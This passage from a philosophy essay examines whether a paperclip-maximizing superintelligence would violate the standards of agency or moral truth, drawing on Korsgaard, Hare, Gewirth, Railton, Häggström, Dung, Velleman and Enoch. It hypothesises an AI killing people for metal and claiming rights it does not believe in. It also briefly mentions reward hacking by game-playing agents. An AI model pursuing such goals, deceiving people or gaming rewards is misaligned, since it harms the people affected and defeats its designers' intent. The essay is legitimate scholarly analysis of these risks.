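If the maximizer melts down a car, its action fits both "I will turn available matter into paperclips" and "I will use anything for my final goal, whatever it is." It also fits many narrower maxims, such as "I will melt cars unless a stronger machine objects." Someone who could choose which maxim to test could make almost any action pass the universalizability test.

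We can't solve this by banning detailed maxims. As Cummiskey explains, Korsgaard distinguishes universality from generality, and she allows maxims to be finely tuned to their circumstances. The usual Kantian answer is to test the maxim the agent really acts on. That maxim is often hard to identify in people, who deceive themselves about their motives. It should be easier to identify in a machine whose decision procedure we know.

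The paperclip maximizer would resist an engineer who tried to make it want staples. An agent that cared about serving its own final goal, whatever that was, would not object, because it would serve the new goal just as faithfully. So the maximizer is acting on the maxim about paperclips rather than one about serving whatever final goal it has, and it can will the maxim about paperclips as a universal law.

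A critic may object that the phrase "available matter" obscures the killing of people. We can restate the maxim as "I will kill people for their metal whenever that results in more paperclips." The maximizer can still will this as a universal law, because it minds being destroyed only if this results in fewer paperclips. Most people couldn't, because they might be among those killed and would mind that.

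### Willing for one case only

Korsgaard thinks that the will itself requires universality. She argues against what she calls particularistic willing, which means willing a maxim for exactly one occasion, with no implications for any other.

Suppose you want both to finish a letter and to go for a swim, and you decide to finish the letter. Korsgaard argues that to make this choice yourself, rather than just watch one desire prevail over the other, you have to identify with the principle on which you choose. Someone who wills for one occasion only has no such principle. There is only the desire that happens to be effective at the time, so nothing distinguishes the person from the desires at work in her. Korsgaard concludes that particularistic willing is not willing at all, because there is no one to do the willing.

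Korsgaard's requirement allows for exceptions, because a maxim can be provisionally universal. The agent takes such a maxim to apply to every relevantly similar case, but will revise it if an unforeseen case comes up.

*Agency and Responsibility* uses the example of Mary to argue that this requirement is still too strict. Mary cheats on her taxes to pay for her child's medical treatment. She fears she would get caught if she made a habit of it, so she decides never to do it again, even if she faces the same difficulty. Mary seems fully in control of what she does. Korsgaard could reply that the fear of getting caught is part of Mary's principle, and that a second fraud would be riskier than the first, which would make the cases relevantly different.

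In *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency*, Garnett gives a better example, taken from Frankfurt. A mother has concluded that she should give up her child for adoption, but when the time comes to sign the papers, she can't bring herself to do it. She hasn't changed her mind about the reasons, but she wants her desire to keep this child to move her now. She needn't want other mothers to do the same, or want to do it again herself with a future child. Yet keeping the child seems to express who she is, and it is odd to deny that she acted.

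In *Universality and the Reflective Self*, Nagel (1996) asks why a self that reflects on its impulses must decide on the basis of reasons, which imply something general or law-like. An agent could step back from a desire, consider it, and just say yes to it.

Even if Korsgaard can answer these objections, her argument doesn't rule out the paperclip maximizer as an agent. The maximizer applies one formula to every choice it makes, so it is about as far from particularistic willing as an agent can be.

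### From my own cases to other people's reasons

The argument about willing for a single case might establish any of three conclusions. The weakest is that an agent must treat relevantly similar cases of its own in the same way. A stronger one is that an agent must accept that the same principle applies to all other agents. The strongest is that reasons are shared, so that each agent's reasons have force for the others.

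The paperclip maximizer treats its own cases alike, since it never wants to make an exception to its own law about melting cars.

The maximizer also accepts its principle for everyone, in the sense that it would welcome everyone acting on it. It needn't believe that everyone *ought* to, since the specification gives it no beliefs about what people ought to do. If universalizability requires such a belief, the maximizer may fall outside the requirement, but if it only requires willing the principle for everyone, the maximizer meets it.

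Korsgaard recognizes that even this isn't enough for morality. She imagines that you and I want the same object, and I think I have a reason to shoot you for it. To be consistent, I must also think that you have a reason to shoot me. I can accept that, conclude that we are at war, and try to shoot first. To avoid this, she has to show that reasons are public, meaning that their force can extend from one person to another.

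One of Korsgaard's arguments compares reasons with words. Wittgenstein argued that no language could be understandable to only one person, because nothing would count as using its words wrongly. Korsgaard thinks a purely private reason is equally impossible. She also describes a student who comes to a teacher's door and asks to talk. The teacher has a letter to finish, so they agree to meet at three the next day. Korsgaard thinks it more natural to say that they reason together than to describe them as acting on private reasons. If their reasons were private, each would have to withdraw, consult their own reasons, and come back to announce the result, until the announcements happened to match.

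That may be true of teachers and students, but the account she finds unnatural fits the maximizer. When dealing with a steel supplier, it would calculate which delivery date would result in the most clips, make an offer, listen to the reply and calculate again. It would understand the supplier's words as well as anyone, and they would agree on a date. So a shared language doesn't seem to force an agent to share its partner's reasons.

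Korsgaard's view that public reasons are roughly the same as agent-neutral ones also complicates the comparison. An agent-neutral goal can be stated without mentioning whose goal it is, and "that there be more paperclips" is such a goal. The maximizer is willing for its reason to have force for everyone, but it won't give any force to our reasons. A woman's wish to go on living affects its choices only if her survival would affect the number of clips.

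Korsgaard would regard this as a failure to share reasons. But the maximizer's disagreement with the woman is more like a disagreement about what is worth having. Anyone could adopt either side's goal, so the maximizer isn't keeping its reasons private. To fault it, Korsgaard must also claim that a person's valuing something gives every agent a reason to take it into account. This claim is much closer to morality than the claim that nobody can will for one case only.

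### Building other people into agency

Samuel (2023), in *Toward a Post-Kantian Constructivism*, reports something like a consensus that nothing substantive follows from a conception of agency thin enough to be uncontroversial. He also thinks Korsgaard starts in the wrong place. If all my obligations come from my authority over myself, then my duty not to hurt you may only be *about* you, not owed to you. Someone who promises herself to smile at strangers, and then is too grumpy to do it, breaks her promise but doesn't wrong the strangers, whereas she would wrong a stranger if she hit him.

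Samuel suggests that agency is social from the beginning, an idea he traces to Fichte and Hegel. On this view, being an agent involves relations of mutual recognition with other actual agents. If he is right, a paperclip maximizer that treated everyone else as equipment wouldn't be an agent at all, even a defective one.

This conception of agency is richer than Korsgaard's, so it is also easier to reject. Suppose a maximizer assembles itself on an empty planet, builds factories and plans a century ahead. Samuel would have to say that nothing on the planet acts. And if another agent landed and the two recognized each other, it isn't obvious what new ability the maximizer would gain that would justify now calling it an agent.

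Bachman (2018) makes a more modest proposal in *Shared Agency in the Kingdom of Ends*. He argues that the moral law is a constitutive principle of *shared* agency, which we exercise when we do things together. He concedes that his view doesn't fully capture the objectivity of morality, and the maximizer illustrates the difficulty. It could avoid joint projects, just as someone who dislikes the rules of chess can refuse to play. It could also deal with people by contract, as it does with its steel supplier, as long as that was useful. If dealing by contract isn't truly acting together, the maximizer has no reason to want more than contracts.

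### A goal without an owner

Many arguments for morality are aimed at egoists. An egoist's goal is agent-relative, because one can't state it without referring to him. He wants *himself* to be rich or safe. If everyone else adopted the same principle, they would pursue their own wealth and safety, which would often harm him. So he has to either explain why he matters more to himself than others do, or accept that they have as good a reason to work against him as he has to work against them.

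Korsgaard, following an argument of Nagel's, imagines that you are tormenting a stranger, who asks you to picture yourself as the victim. In that position you would feel resentment as well as dislike, and would think your tormentor was obliged to stop. But you are only one person among others, so if your objection would oblige your tormentor to stop, the stranger's objection obliges you to stop.

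The argument works on the tormentor because he would object on his own behalf. The paperclip maximizer would object to being melted down only if this meant fewer paperclips. If it contained enough steel for three million clips and expected to make only two million more before it wore out, it would help with the dismantling. Any complaint it had would be about lost paperclips, not about how someone had treated it, so it has no objection that it could consistently extend to the stranger.

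This is also why the maximizer differs from Plato's tyrant, to whom Korsgaard might compare it. The tyrant wants power for himself and would be appalled if everyone else tried to seize it, while the maximizer wants nothing for itself. Smith's argument about protecting other people's rational capacities had the same problem, since the maximizer gives no special weight to its own.

The maximizer promotes its own goal and not the staple machine's, but this doesn't mean that it privileges itself. As we saw, it would scrap itself for one more clip. Its goal explains why it would make this choice, but it would do so for the sake of the extra clip, not for the sake of its goal.

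### Hare's fanatic

Moral philosophers discussed this kind of agent long before anyone imagined a paperclip maximizer. The British philosopher R. M. Hare held that making a moral judgment means prescribing something for everyone in a relevantly similar situation, including oneself. In the 1960s he illustrated this with a creditor who considers having his debtor imprisoned, but who also owes money to a third man. If the creditor judges that people in his position ought to imprison their debtors, he is prescribing that he should go to prison too. He can't accept this, so he has to give up the judgment.

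Hare then considered a Nazi who believes that all Jews should die. Suppose we show him convincing evidence that he and his wife are both of Jewish descent. Hare thought most Nazis would be unable to conclude that they and their children should go to the death camps. But a few might, and Hare called them fanatics. They hold an ideal so strongly that they would sacrifice everyone's interests to it, including their own. He admitted that their position was logically consistent, and took comfort in how rare they were.

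The paperclip maximizer is a fanatic in this sense, and an easier case to describe. A human fanatic has to overcome his love for his family and his fear of death. He also usually relies on false beliefs, so correcting them may change his mind. The maximizer has no competing concerns, and all its relevant beliefs fit the evidence. Trying to correct its beliefs or pointing out what its victims stand to lose would give it no reason to reconsider.

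Hare later tried to strengthen his argument by claiming that if I fully understand what it is like to be you, with your preferences, then I acquire an equally strong preference about what should happen to me if I were in your position. A fanatic who understood all his victims would have to weigh their preferences against his own, and would nearly always find that theirs were stronger.

The maximizer could predict exactly how its victims would feel and behave, but its utility would still depend only on the number of paperclips. Hare could reply that it doesn't fully understand their pain, because nobody can fully understand pain without minding it. Perhaps something like this is true of creatures who have felt pain. But if understanding pain includes minding it by definition, then saying that the maximizer lacks understanding only repeats that it doesn't care. If understanding doesn't include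 minding by definition, Hare needs some reason to think that any intelligence able to represent a preference will come to share it.

The maximizer can also avoid the universalizability requirement by making no moral judgments, an option Hare allowed everyone. It can make paperclips without claiming that anyone ought to.

### Gewirth's argument

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to close off this escape by starting from something that no agent can deny. Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, sets out the main steps, which each agent goes through from its own point of view:

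1. I act voluntarily, for some purpose.
2. I regard that purpose as good, by whatever standard I use.
3. I can't act for any purpose without freedom and well-being.
4. I must therefore regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
5. I must therefore claim a right to them, which means that others ought not to take them away.
6. I have this right because I am an agent with purposes, so all other agents with purposes have it too.

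Gewirth concluded that all agents must respect the freedom and well-being of those their actions affect, as well as their own. He called this the principle of generic consistency. An agent who violated it would contradict a commitment it made just by acting.

Kornai is a computer scientist, and he hopes to turn this into a formally verified proof. No machine, however intelligent, can square the circle with ruler and compass. If Gewirth's argument were equally secure, he reasons, it would bind any machine that could follow it, whatever its utility function, and would override the orthogonality thesis for such machines. In slides from a later talk, Kornai (2025), in *Ultrafinitism and epistemic limitations*, adds that an agent submits itself to the principle by declaring that it can set its own goals. (The paperclip maximizer could truthfully say this only of its instrumental goals, but Gewirth's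 first step requires only that it act for purposes.)

The maximizer can follow much of Gewirth's argument. It acts for a purpose and ranks outcomes with more clips higher, which is enough for "good" in the undemanding sense of the second step. It needs to be able to act, and it needs materials, energy and working equipment, its nearest equivalent of well-being. Kornai points out that Omohundro and Bostrom list similar things among the goals almost any intelligent agent would have.

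A paperclip maximizer can protect its steel without claiming a right to it. A chess player needs her queen and tries hard to protect it, but she doesn't think her opponent is obliged to leave it alone. Similarly, the maximizer can prefer that nobody take its steel, build walls around it, and pay people to stay away, without being committed to the view that taking the steel would wrong it. It may tell people that they would be wronging it, if they respond to such claims, but it can say so without believing it.

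Gewirth anticipated that someone might refuse to make any claims about rights. His defenders reply that if the maximizer denies that others ought to leave its freedom and resources alone, it has to accept that they may take them, and therefore that it may be without them. This contradicts its earlier claim that it *must* have them.

The machine "must" have steel in the sense that it can't make clips without it, and others "may" take the steel in the sense that the machine recognizes no rule against it. These claims are compatible, just as a chess player must keep her queen to win and her opponent may capture it.

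A Gewirthian will answer that the chess player has agreed to a game, while the maximizer is committed to its project and so is doing more than reporting what the project requires. For someone committed to a purpose, "I must have this" is a demand on anyone who might interfere, and an agent who didn't make the demand wouldn't be wholehearted about the purpose. This may describe how people feel about their most important projects. But the maximizer's commitment consists in doing whatever results in the most clips. Its walls show how committed it is, and a sincere demand would add nothing to that commitment.

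Critics of the argument often suspect that it contains a mistake. Kornai quotes Kai Nielsen, who thinks the conclusion "just has to be wrong" and that the remaining task is to find the error. Kornai fairly replies that such critics should look for specific holes. The step from needing something to having a right to it is one, at least for the maximizer.

The last step has another gap. Suppose the maximizer does claim a right to its steel, but says it has this right only because it makes paperclips efficiently. Then other agents wouldn't automatically have the same right. Gewirth's defenders argue that this restriction is insincere. If the machine became inefficient, it would still need freedom and well-being to act, so it would still claim a right to them. They conclude that it must really be claiming the right because it is an agent.

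This is persuasive about human beings, because people who lose their special talents don't usually stop wanting to live as they choose. But as we have seen, the paperclip maximizer would help take itself apart and hand its steel to a more efficient machine if it contained enough steel for three million clips and could expect to make only two million more.

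## Moral realism and the claim that the goal is a mistake

Gewirth tried to show that the maximizer contradicts itself. A moral realist can make the simpler complaint that the machine is wrong. Moral realism is the view that there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks or wants. If one of them is that paperclips aren't worth a world full of people, a machine that trades the world for paperclips has made a mistake, however consistent it is. A machine far better than we are at finding things out should presumably notice that mistake.

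### Why a superintelligence might learn moral truths

Realists often compare moral truths to mathematical ones. Numbers can't be observed, yet the maximizer couldn't design a factory without mathematics. It presumably also knows modal truths, which concern what is possible or necessary, such as that nothing can be entirely red and entirely green at once. If general reasoning can discover truths like these, a realist will ask why it couldn't discover moral truths too.

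Being able to imagine a brilliant machine with this one gap doesn't make the gap likely. We can also imagine a brilliant biologist who rejects evolution but is right about everything else. Nobody would expect a far more intelligent scientist to reject it, because the abilities that make her good at the rest of biology would lead her to accept it.

It also doesn't matter much that the machine's makers only wanted paperclips. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, not for moral insight, but it gave them a general ability to reason, and people have since used that ability to criticize their own instincts. Some have concluded that disgust at a harmless practice is no reason to forbid it. Parfit concluded that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is. Building a machine to make paperclips could likewise give it a general ability to reason, which it could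 use to criticize its own goal.

Clever people with no conscience look like counterexamples. A realist can reply that clever people disagree about most of philosophy, yet a much greater intelligence might still be able to settle the questions. The realist can add that people often fail to do what they know they should, so a clever villain may know that he is doing wrong. This second reply is risky because it allows that an agent can know what is right and still not do it.

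The comparison with mathematics is weakest in how mistakes come to light. If someone claims that there is a largest prime number, we can multiply all the primes together and add one. The result must have a prime factor that wasn't on the list, which contradicts the claim. If an engineer gets a calculation wrong, the bridge may fall down. But nobody has derived a contradiction from the claim that only paperclips matter, and a machine that acts on it won't end up with fewer paperclips. Making the machine's moral opinions more coherent might therefore not make them truer.

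The realist can answer that reasoning not only removes inconsistencies but also lets us grasp truths that our earlier opinions didn't contain. If so, the realist has to explain why greater intelligence would bring more of this insight, when very intelligent philosophers have held many incompatible moral views.

### Railton on ethical learning

Peter Railton's *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020) suggests there may be a "root connection" between becoming fully sensitive to evidence and becoming fully sensitive to ethically relevant features of the world. If so, a designer couldn't remove a highly intelligent system's sensitivity to ethics without damaging the rest of its intelligence. The argument doesn't require any special insight into moral truths.

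Some of his evidence comes from children. Infants can't predict what will happen around them without predicting what people will do, so they learn to model what other people want and believe. They may begin by assuming that everyone's mind is like their own, but they make better predictions once they model other people's minds as different from theirs. They also watch how adults deal with third parties, which helps them decide whom to imitate. By the age of three or four, children question a rule from someone in authority if they think it is harmful or unfair.

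Railton also cites research finding that psychopaths, whom people often imagine as cold and supremely rational, have serious problems with attention, impulse control and foreseeing bad outcomes, even for themselves. He admits that people with "Machiavellian" personalities can be intelligent and do very well by taking advantage of others, but exploiting a community that shares knowledge is different from building one. In his example, self-driving cars that pool what they learn would learn to drive safely much sooner than cars that each use their data for strategic advantage.

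The evidence about psychopaths concerns human brains, in which one disorder may cause both problems. The maximizer has no trouble with attention or planning. The evidence about children is more relevant, because any machine that deals with people has to model them. But Railton defines sensitivity to ethical concerns as the capacity to detect ethically relevant features and to respond appropriately to them, and modelling people explains only the capacity to detect them. Railton says that an artificial system could have a form of empathy if it modelled people's inner states and gave "intrinsic weight" to their goals. The maximizer would model people's inner states, since that helps it buy steel, but it gives no intrinsic weight to anyone's goals.

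The point about communities doesn't apply well to the maximizer either. If a thousand copies of it worked in different mines, they would all want there to be more paperclips, whoever made them, so no copy could gain by hiding what it knew from the others. They would share their data as freely as Railton's cooperative cars. People need norms of honesty and fairness to build such a community because their interests conflict.

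Dung notes that Railton's suggestion is, strictly speaking, compatible with the orthogonality thesis, because Railton claims only that morality might tend to develop along with intelligence, not that every possible superintelligence would be moral. To undermine the thesis, Dung thinks, one would have to show that some problem-solving abilities require particular final goals. He sees some evidence against this in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximize a reward that its designers specify. Engineers can use almost any reward, as long as the system earns it often enough. Some programs trained on video games have learned to move in circles forever, collecting points, instead of playing as the designers intended. Dung leaves open whether a system could learn to solve the full range of real-world problems from just any reward. If it couldn't, Railton might be right.

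### Realism is not enough

Even a machine that learned moral truths might ignore them. In 2018 Häggström examined moral realism as one of four possible weaknesses in the standard theory of AI goals. Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, judged the criticisms "far from conclusive". In his later reply to Müller and Cannon, Häggström set out three conditions that would all have to hold:

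- There are objective moral truths.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what they are.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them will act on them.

He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. The third condition matters because a machine like his Go player could foresee the suffering a massacre would cause and still carry it out. Realism makes it more plausible that such a machine would stop, but moral truth must still be able to motivate it.

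Häggström is sceptical that all three conditions hold, but he doesn't rule it out. He accepts that a superintelligent paperclip maximizer would probably give up its goal if they did. But that might not save us. If the moral truth is that pleasure is the only good, the machine might convert all available matter, including people, into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which we keep the Milky Way and leave the other hundred billion or so galaxies for this purpose.

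Even people who think there are moral truths disagree about the third condition. *Superintelligence 9*, a post for a reading group on Bostrom's book, quotes the philosopher John Danaher on what he calls the motivating belief objection. According to this objection, some true beliefs necessarily motivate whoever has them, so a machine that acquires enough true beliefs can't have just any goal. Hume held that beliefs never motivate by themselves. Bostrom replies, without relying on Hume, that an agent might have another desire strong enough to override the effect of its moral beliefs. Danaher expects a staunch realist to answer that the motivation from moral beliefs would itself be overwhelming.

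A weak moral motive wouldn't protect people much. Suppose a machine's moral beliefs lead it to count each human life as worth 1,000 paperclips. It could build a factory that would make a billion clips but kill the 10,000 people who live on the site. The lives count for only ten million clips, so it builds the factory. It would still have given up 999 clips to save one person, so its moral beliefs do motivate it, and it isn't strictly a paperclip maximizer. If moral knowledge always brings some motivation, a true paperclip maximizer can't have moral knowledge, but a machine that is almost as dangerous can.

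### What internalism does and doesn't predict

Moral internalism is the usual basis for the third condition. In its strong form, it is the view that anyone who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something necessarily has a reason, or is motivated, to do it. Dung points out that many internalists accept only a weaker claim, for example that this is true of people who are psychologically normal or practically rational. A superintelligence might be neither. Many also think that other motives can defeat the moral one. Dung grants the strong form for the sake of argument, but argues that we still couldn't use it to predict how a superintelligence would behave.

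His reason is that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgment. Philosophers have long discussed amoralists, people who understand morality very well but don't care about it. An amoralist could be an excellent professor of ethics who writes good papers, gives wise advice, and says "I ought to keep my promise" at the right moments, without feeling any inclination to keep it. Strong internalists usually accept that such a person could exist, and deny only that she sincerely judges that she ought to keep her promise. Perhaps she lacks the concept, or uses "ought" as if in quotation marks, to mean what other people call an obligation.

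The same applies to a superintelligence that says "killing is wrong" and then turns everyone into paperclips. Strong internalism is compatible with this happening and implies only that the machine wasn't making a sincere moral judgment, which Dung calls "not comforting".

Suppose a doctor announces that nobody really believes in a diet unless they are tempted to follow it. Even if he is right, his announcement will reduce the number of people who count as believing in the diet without making anyone thinner.

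According to Dung, internalists say that the amoralist's moral judgments aren't genuine because they don't motivate her in the right way, which has nothing to do with how clever she is. So although a realist might object that a superintelligence is better than us at practically everything, it doesn't follow that it must be better at making sincere moral judgments. This makes it hard for the realist to combine Häggström's second and third conditions. If knowing a moral truth includes being moved by it, the machine's intelligence doesn't guarantee that it will know moral truths. If knowing a moral truth requires only understanding the arguments and getting the answer right, the machine may well know it, but internalism no longer implies that it will care.

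Dung also cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey, the largest survey of professional philosophers. Among metaethicists, the philosophers who study the nature of morality, 65.35% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 41.18% accepted or leaned towards internalism. Slightly more, 44.80%, accepted or leaned towards externalism, the view that a person can sincerely make a moral judgment without being moved by it.

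He warns that the survey figures don't show how these views are correlated. If the same people answered both questions, the share who accept both realism and internalism could be between about 6.5% and 41.2%. If the two views were unrelated, it would be about 27%. It is probably lower, since Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists. A realist who is an externalist can say that the maximizer's goal is terrible, but has no reason to expect the maximizer to change it after learning this.

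### From being wrong to being a bad agent

Whether or not it would change its goal, the maximizer might be wrong to have it, but an agent can be wrong without being defective as an agent. A doctor in 1700 who bled her patients was badly mistaken about medicine and may have killed people, but nobody thinks this made her less of an agent. Likewise, if paperclips are worthless, the maximizer has the wrong goal, but that error doesn't make it fail the standards of agency.

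To show that this error is a failure of agency, a realist needs a further premise connecting action with value. The traditional candidate is the guise of the good. Tenenbaum's handbook entry *The Guise of the Good* states it as the thesis that whenever we do something intentionally, we take doing it to be good. "Good" is meant broadly here, so an agent might see an action as pleasant or interesting rather than morally right. The idea goes back at least to Plato, and Kant called it an old formula of the schools. Some philosophers apply it to every desire as well as every intentional action. Gregory thinks such a constraint applies better to desires than to actions, because our views about value affect our actions through our desires. The choice makes little difference for the maximizer, because a single desire explains everything it does.

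The thesis seems to explain why some answers to the question "Why are you doing that?" satisfy us and others don't. If a man says he is pumping water so that it will go a mile further south, we still want to know why he wants it there, but if he says it will reach children who have no clean water, we understand. The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined someone who finds every green book in his house, spreads them on the roof, and says he is doing it for no particular reason. Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he comes across, though he doesn't want to listen to anything. We can see what these people are doing, but it baffles us because we can't see what they think is good about it.

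If we ask the maximizer why it is melting a car, it can say that the steel will make more paperclips, but it can't give a reason for wanting more paperclips. Its plans are far more elaborate than those of the man with the radios, and each step makes sense given the next, but its final goal is just as baffling as his.

On some versions of the thesis, action also has a standard of success, because it aims at the good as belief aims at truth. An action then succeeds by its own standard only if it really is good. If all action aims at the good, an agent that pursues something worthless fails at what it was already trying to do, which is what the realist needs to show.

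Tenenbaum thinks aiming at the good has an advantage over other aims, such as self-understanding. If I can get rich by doing something that makes a little less sense to me, it is hard to see why I shouldn't. But I can't in the same way ask why I shouldn't give up some of what is good to get something else, because if I think the trade is worth making, I already regard the other thing as better.

### Velleman's objections

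In *The Guise of the Good and the Agential Perspective on Action*, Kirwin (2023) describes a backlash against the thesis and names Rosalind Hursthouse, Kieran Setiya, Michael Stocker and Velleman as critics. In *The Guise of the Good*, Velleman (1992) complains that the agent in most philosophy of action is "a square", who never does anything without seeing some value in it. He wants a theory with room for agents who are silly, disaffected or satanic.

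Velleman begins with young children, who want things long before they have the idea that something can be worth wanting. Adults teach them that idea partly by correcting the desires they already have. So wanting something can't consist in believing that it is good.

A defender might say that a child who wants a biscuit *regards* having one as good, even without a belief about goodness. Velleman accepts this if it means only that the child regards having the biscuit as something to be brought about. But he denies that this is a value judgment, because a desire isn't an attempt to get value right in the way that a belief is an attempt to get the truth right. He thinks desire aims only at what is attainable. We can wish for what we think is impossible, but we can't desire it.

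Velleman borrows a comparison from Anscombe, who said that beliefs are like an inventory of what is on the shelves and desires are like a shopping list. He adds that people write shopping lists for different purposes. Someone might list what the household needs, or might write a list to make holding a lottery ticket more exciting. Both lists contain things to buy, but only the first gives anyone a reason to go shopping. The maximizer's utility function is like a list with "paperclips" written on it. Nothing in the specification implies that anybody, including the machine, wrote the list by considering what was needed.

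Velleman also argues that people can pursue something because it is bad. In Milton's *Paradise Lost*, Satan says "Evil be thou my Good". Anscombe suggested that Satan might see something good in evil, such as freedom from submission. Velleman calls this a "rather sappy Satan", since he turns out to love liberty and glory. Velleman's other example is a man in despair who smashes his crockery. The man does it because smashing it is worthless, and he would stop if it seemed a good thing to do. He isn't trying to feel better, because that seems as pointless to him as everything else.

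Tenenbaum replies that Satan isn't attracted to badness as such, since he shows no interest in disgusting food or badly played music. That seems a fair point about Satan, but it doesn't help with the maximizer, which doesn't pursue paperclips for their worthlessness. The machine is more like the child with the biscuit, who pursues something without any view about its worth, so Velleman's first objection matters most here.

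### Setiya's objections

Setiya argues that the thesis adds an unnecessary condition. Suppose, with Anscombe, that acting intentionally requires knowing what you are doing and why. According to Tenenbaum's summary, Setiya points out that the "why" refers to the reason that explains your action, which needn't justify it. Everyone agrees that people sometimes act for bad reasons. So it seems possible for someone to know both that she is acting for a certain reason and that it is a bad one. She would then be acting intentionally without seeing her action as good.

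The maximizer meets the condition that Setiya keeps. It knows that it is melting the car and that it is doing so because the steel will make more clips.

Tenenbaum suspects that Setiya's argument wrongly moves from how other people see an action to how the agent sees it. I can say that you believe, on poor evidence, that it will rain, but I can't easily form that belief myself on evidence I consider inadequate. Similarly, you may be able to explain my action by a reason you know to be bad, but it doesn't follow that I can choose to act on a reason that *I* know to be bad.

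This is a good reply if the agent has a low opinion of its reason, but the maximizer might have no opinion about whether making clips is a good reason. Someone who says "It's raining, but I don't believe it" sounds incoherent because she seems to take back what she has just said. The maximizer isn't taking anything back when it melts a car for its steel if it has never judged whether clips are worth having.

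*Intelligibility and the Guise of the Good* discusses another of Setiya's objections, that seeing an action as good isn't enough to make it intelligible. This is plausible in the maximizer's case. If the machine told us that it made paperclips because they were good, we would be as puzzled as before and would want to know what was good about them. Anscombe might say that it hadn't given a real answer yet. But if only certain answers will do, an action may be intelligible to us because we share the agent's concerns, not because the agent sees the action as good.

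### Two ways to read the maximizer

If the guise of the good is true anyway, the maximizer might mistakenly judge paperclips to be good. Tenenbaum distinguishes two versions of the thesis, which give different accounts of this judgment.

On what he calls the content version, the maximizer believes that making paperclips is good. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the realist's argument. Its beliefs fit its evidence, so if a sufficiently intelligent agent can learn that paperclips are worthless, the maximizer will learn this and drop the belief. But its goal is fixed, so it will go on making them. It will then be pursuing something it doesn't believe is good, which no agent can do intentionally on this version of the thesis. The maximizer could keep the belief only if it couldn't discover the moral truth, and then the realist couldn't accuse it of overlooking something it should have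 noticed.

On the attitude version, anyone who intentionally pursues something thereby holds it to be good, whatever they believe. Tenenbaum uses this version to explain weakness of will. A student watches a whole television series while believing that it would be better to study for her exam. She acts on the appearance that watching is good, like someone who trusts an optical illusion after measuring the lines. The maximizer would be in this state permanently. It could know that paperclips are worthless and still, by pursuing them, hold them to be good.

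This is the most promising version for the realist, because it makes the machine wrong by a standard that applies to it just because it acts. But whether it succeeds depends on how much "holding to be good" involves. If it means only treating clips as something to bring about, the maximizer certainly does so, but Velleman's objection applies, and there may be no judgment that could be mistaken. If it means trying to judge correctly what is worth bringing about, that judgment could be mistaken, but nothing in the maximizer's specification suggests that it tries to do this. The student probably does try, which is why she feels guilty when the series ends.

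The other possibility is that the maximizer makes no value judgments. This seems the more natural reading of the specification, which doesn't mention value. On this reading, the machine is no more mistaken about what paperclips are worth than a thermostat is about the ideal temperature for a room. But if the guise of the good is true, the machine also never acts intentionally, so it isn't an agent in the relevant sense. A realist who accepts this can no longer say that the maximizer pursues the good but is mistaken about what it is.

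Tenenbaum mentions a version of the thesis, inspired by Aristotle, that might allow something in between. On this view, all animals pursue what is good for the kind of creature they are. Cats hunt mice because it is in their nature, and hunting is good for them even though they don't think about goodness. Human beings, unlike other animals, represent their own good to themselves and act on that representation. One could say that the maximizer, too, pursues what is good for its kind. But if its kind is defined by making paperclips, then making them is good for it, and the realist can no longer claim that its goal is a mistake.

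## What failing a standard would amount to

Suppose a constitutivist proves that every agent aims to understand itself, and points out to the paperclip maximizer that it has no such aim. The maximizer can answer that it then isn't an agent and doesn't care about being one. In *Agency, shmagency*, Enoch (2006) turned this kind of answer into the best-known objection to constitutivism.

### Content to be a shmagent

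Enoch imagines a "shmagent", a being very like an agent but without whatever aim constitutivists say all agents have. The shmagent says, "Classify my bodily movements and indeed me as you like," and asks why it should be an agent.

The question is fair to ask about chess, whose rules don't give anyone a reason to play. If agency is like chess, its standards bind only those who have a reason to be agents, and that reason has to come from something other than agency. Enoch objects that constitutivists promised to derive all reasons from the nature of agency and can't derive this one, though he doesn't deny that it may exist.

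The maximizer closely resembles a shmagent, except that it doesn't care about being one. It would care about being an agent only if that helped it make more paperclips. For example, if steel suppliers gave certified agents a 2% discount, it would apply for certification.

### Whether anyone can ask from outside

Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replies that agency differs from chess in two ways. First, it covers everything else we do on purpose, including playing chess, giving it up and deciding whether to take it up. Second, agency is "closed", meaning that people can't step outside it to assess it. Someone can stop playing chess while she considers whether it is worth her time, but she can't stop being an agent while she considers whether to be one, because weighing reasons for and against something is what agents do.

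People can still stop being agents. A patient who agrees to a general anaesthetic chooses to stop being one for a few hours, but she is still an agent when she makes that choice.

Ferrero concludes that a shmagent can't raise Enoch's question. If it is really asking for reasons and assessing the answers, it is already an agent, and if it is indifferent to reasons, its words are no more of a challenge than a trained parrot's. Enoch also considers someone who takes part in agency only half-heartedly, under protest. Ferrero answers that going through the motions is itself a way of acting, so nobody can pretend to be an agent without being one. A person who pretends to play chess isn't playing chess, but she is still pretending on purpose.

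Velleman also argues that a request for a reason makes sense only if something determines what would count as a good answer. "Why choose to be an agent?" is about a choice, and choosing is something agents do, so he thinks the standards of agency must settle it. But considerations from outside an activity can bear on how to engage in it. A chess hustler who hopes to raise the stakes has a reason to lose the first game, and that reason doesn't come from the rules of chess. Velleman would have to show that nothing outside agency could bear on our choices in the same way, which Enoch disputes.

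These replies work best on a person who asks why she should be an agent, because she has already begun to deliberate. The maximizer may never ask. It calculates which action will produce the most paperclips, and that calculation doesn't depend on whether it is an agent. Ferrero can rightly say that a machine that never asks doesn't challenge constitutivism. But this doesn't show that the standards of agency apply to the machine, because a machine outside those standards might not ask either.

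Suppose someone offers the maximizer 50 clips to debate Enoch's objection for an hour. It presents the objection, follows the reply and answers it. By Ferrero's account, it is exercising agency, and if it is only pretending to care about the question, the pretence is an exercise of agency too. But this shows only that the maximizer is committed to what the debate requires, such as following an argument and choosing effective means of earning its clips. It does both very well. The debate doesn't commit it to wanting self-understanding for its own sake or to sparing people's lives. Ferrero sets aside whether such norms follow from agency, and defends only the general strategy of looking for them in agency.

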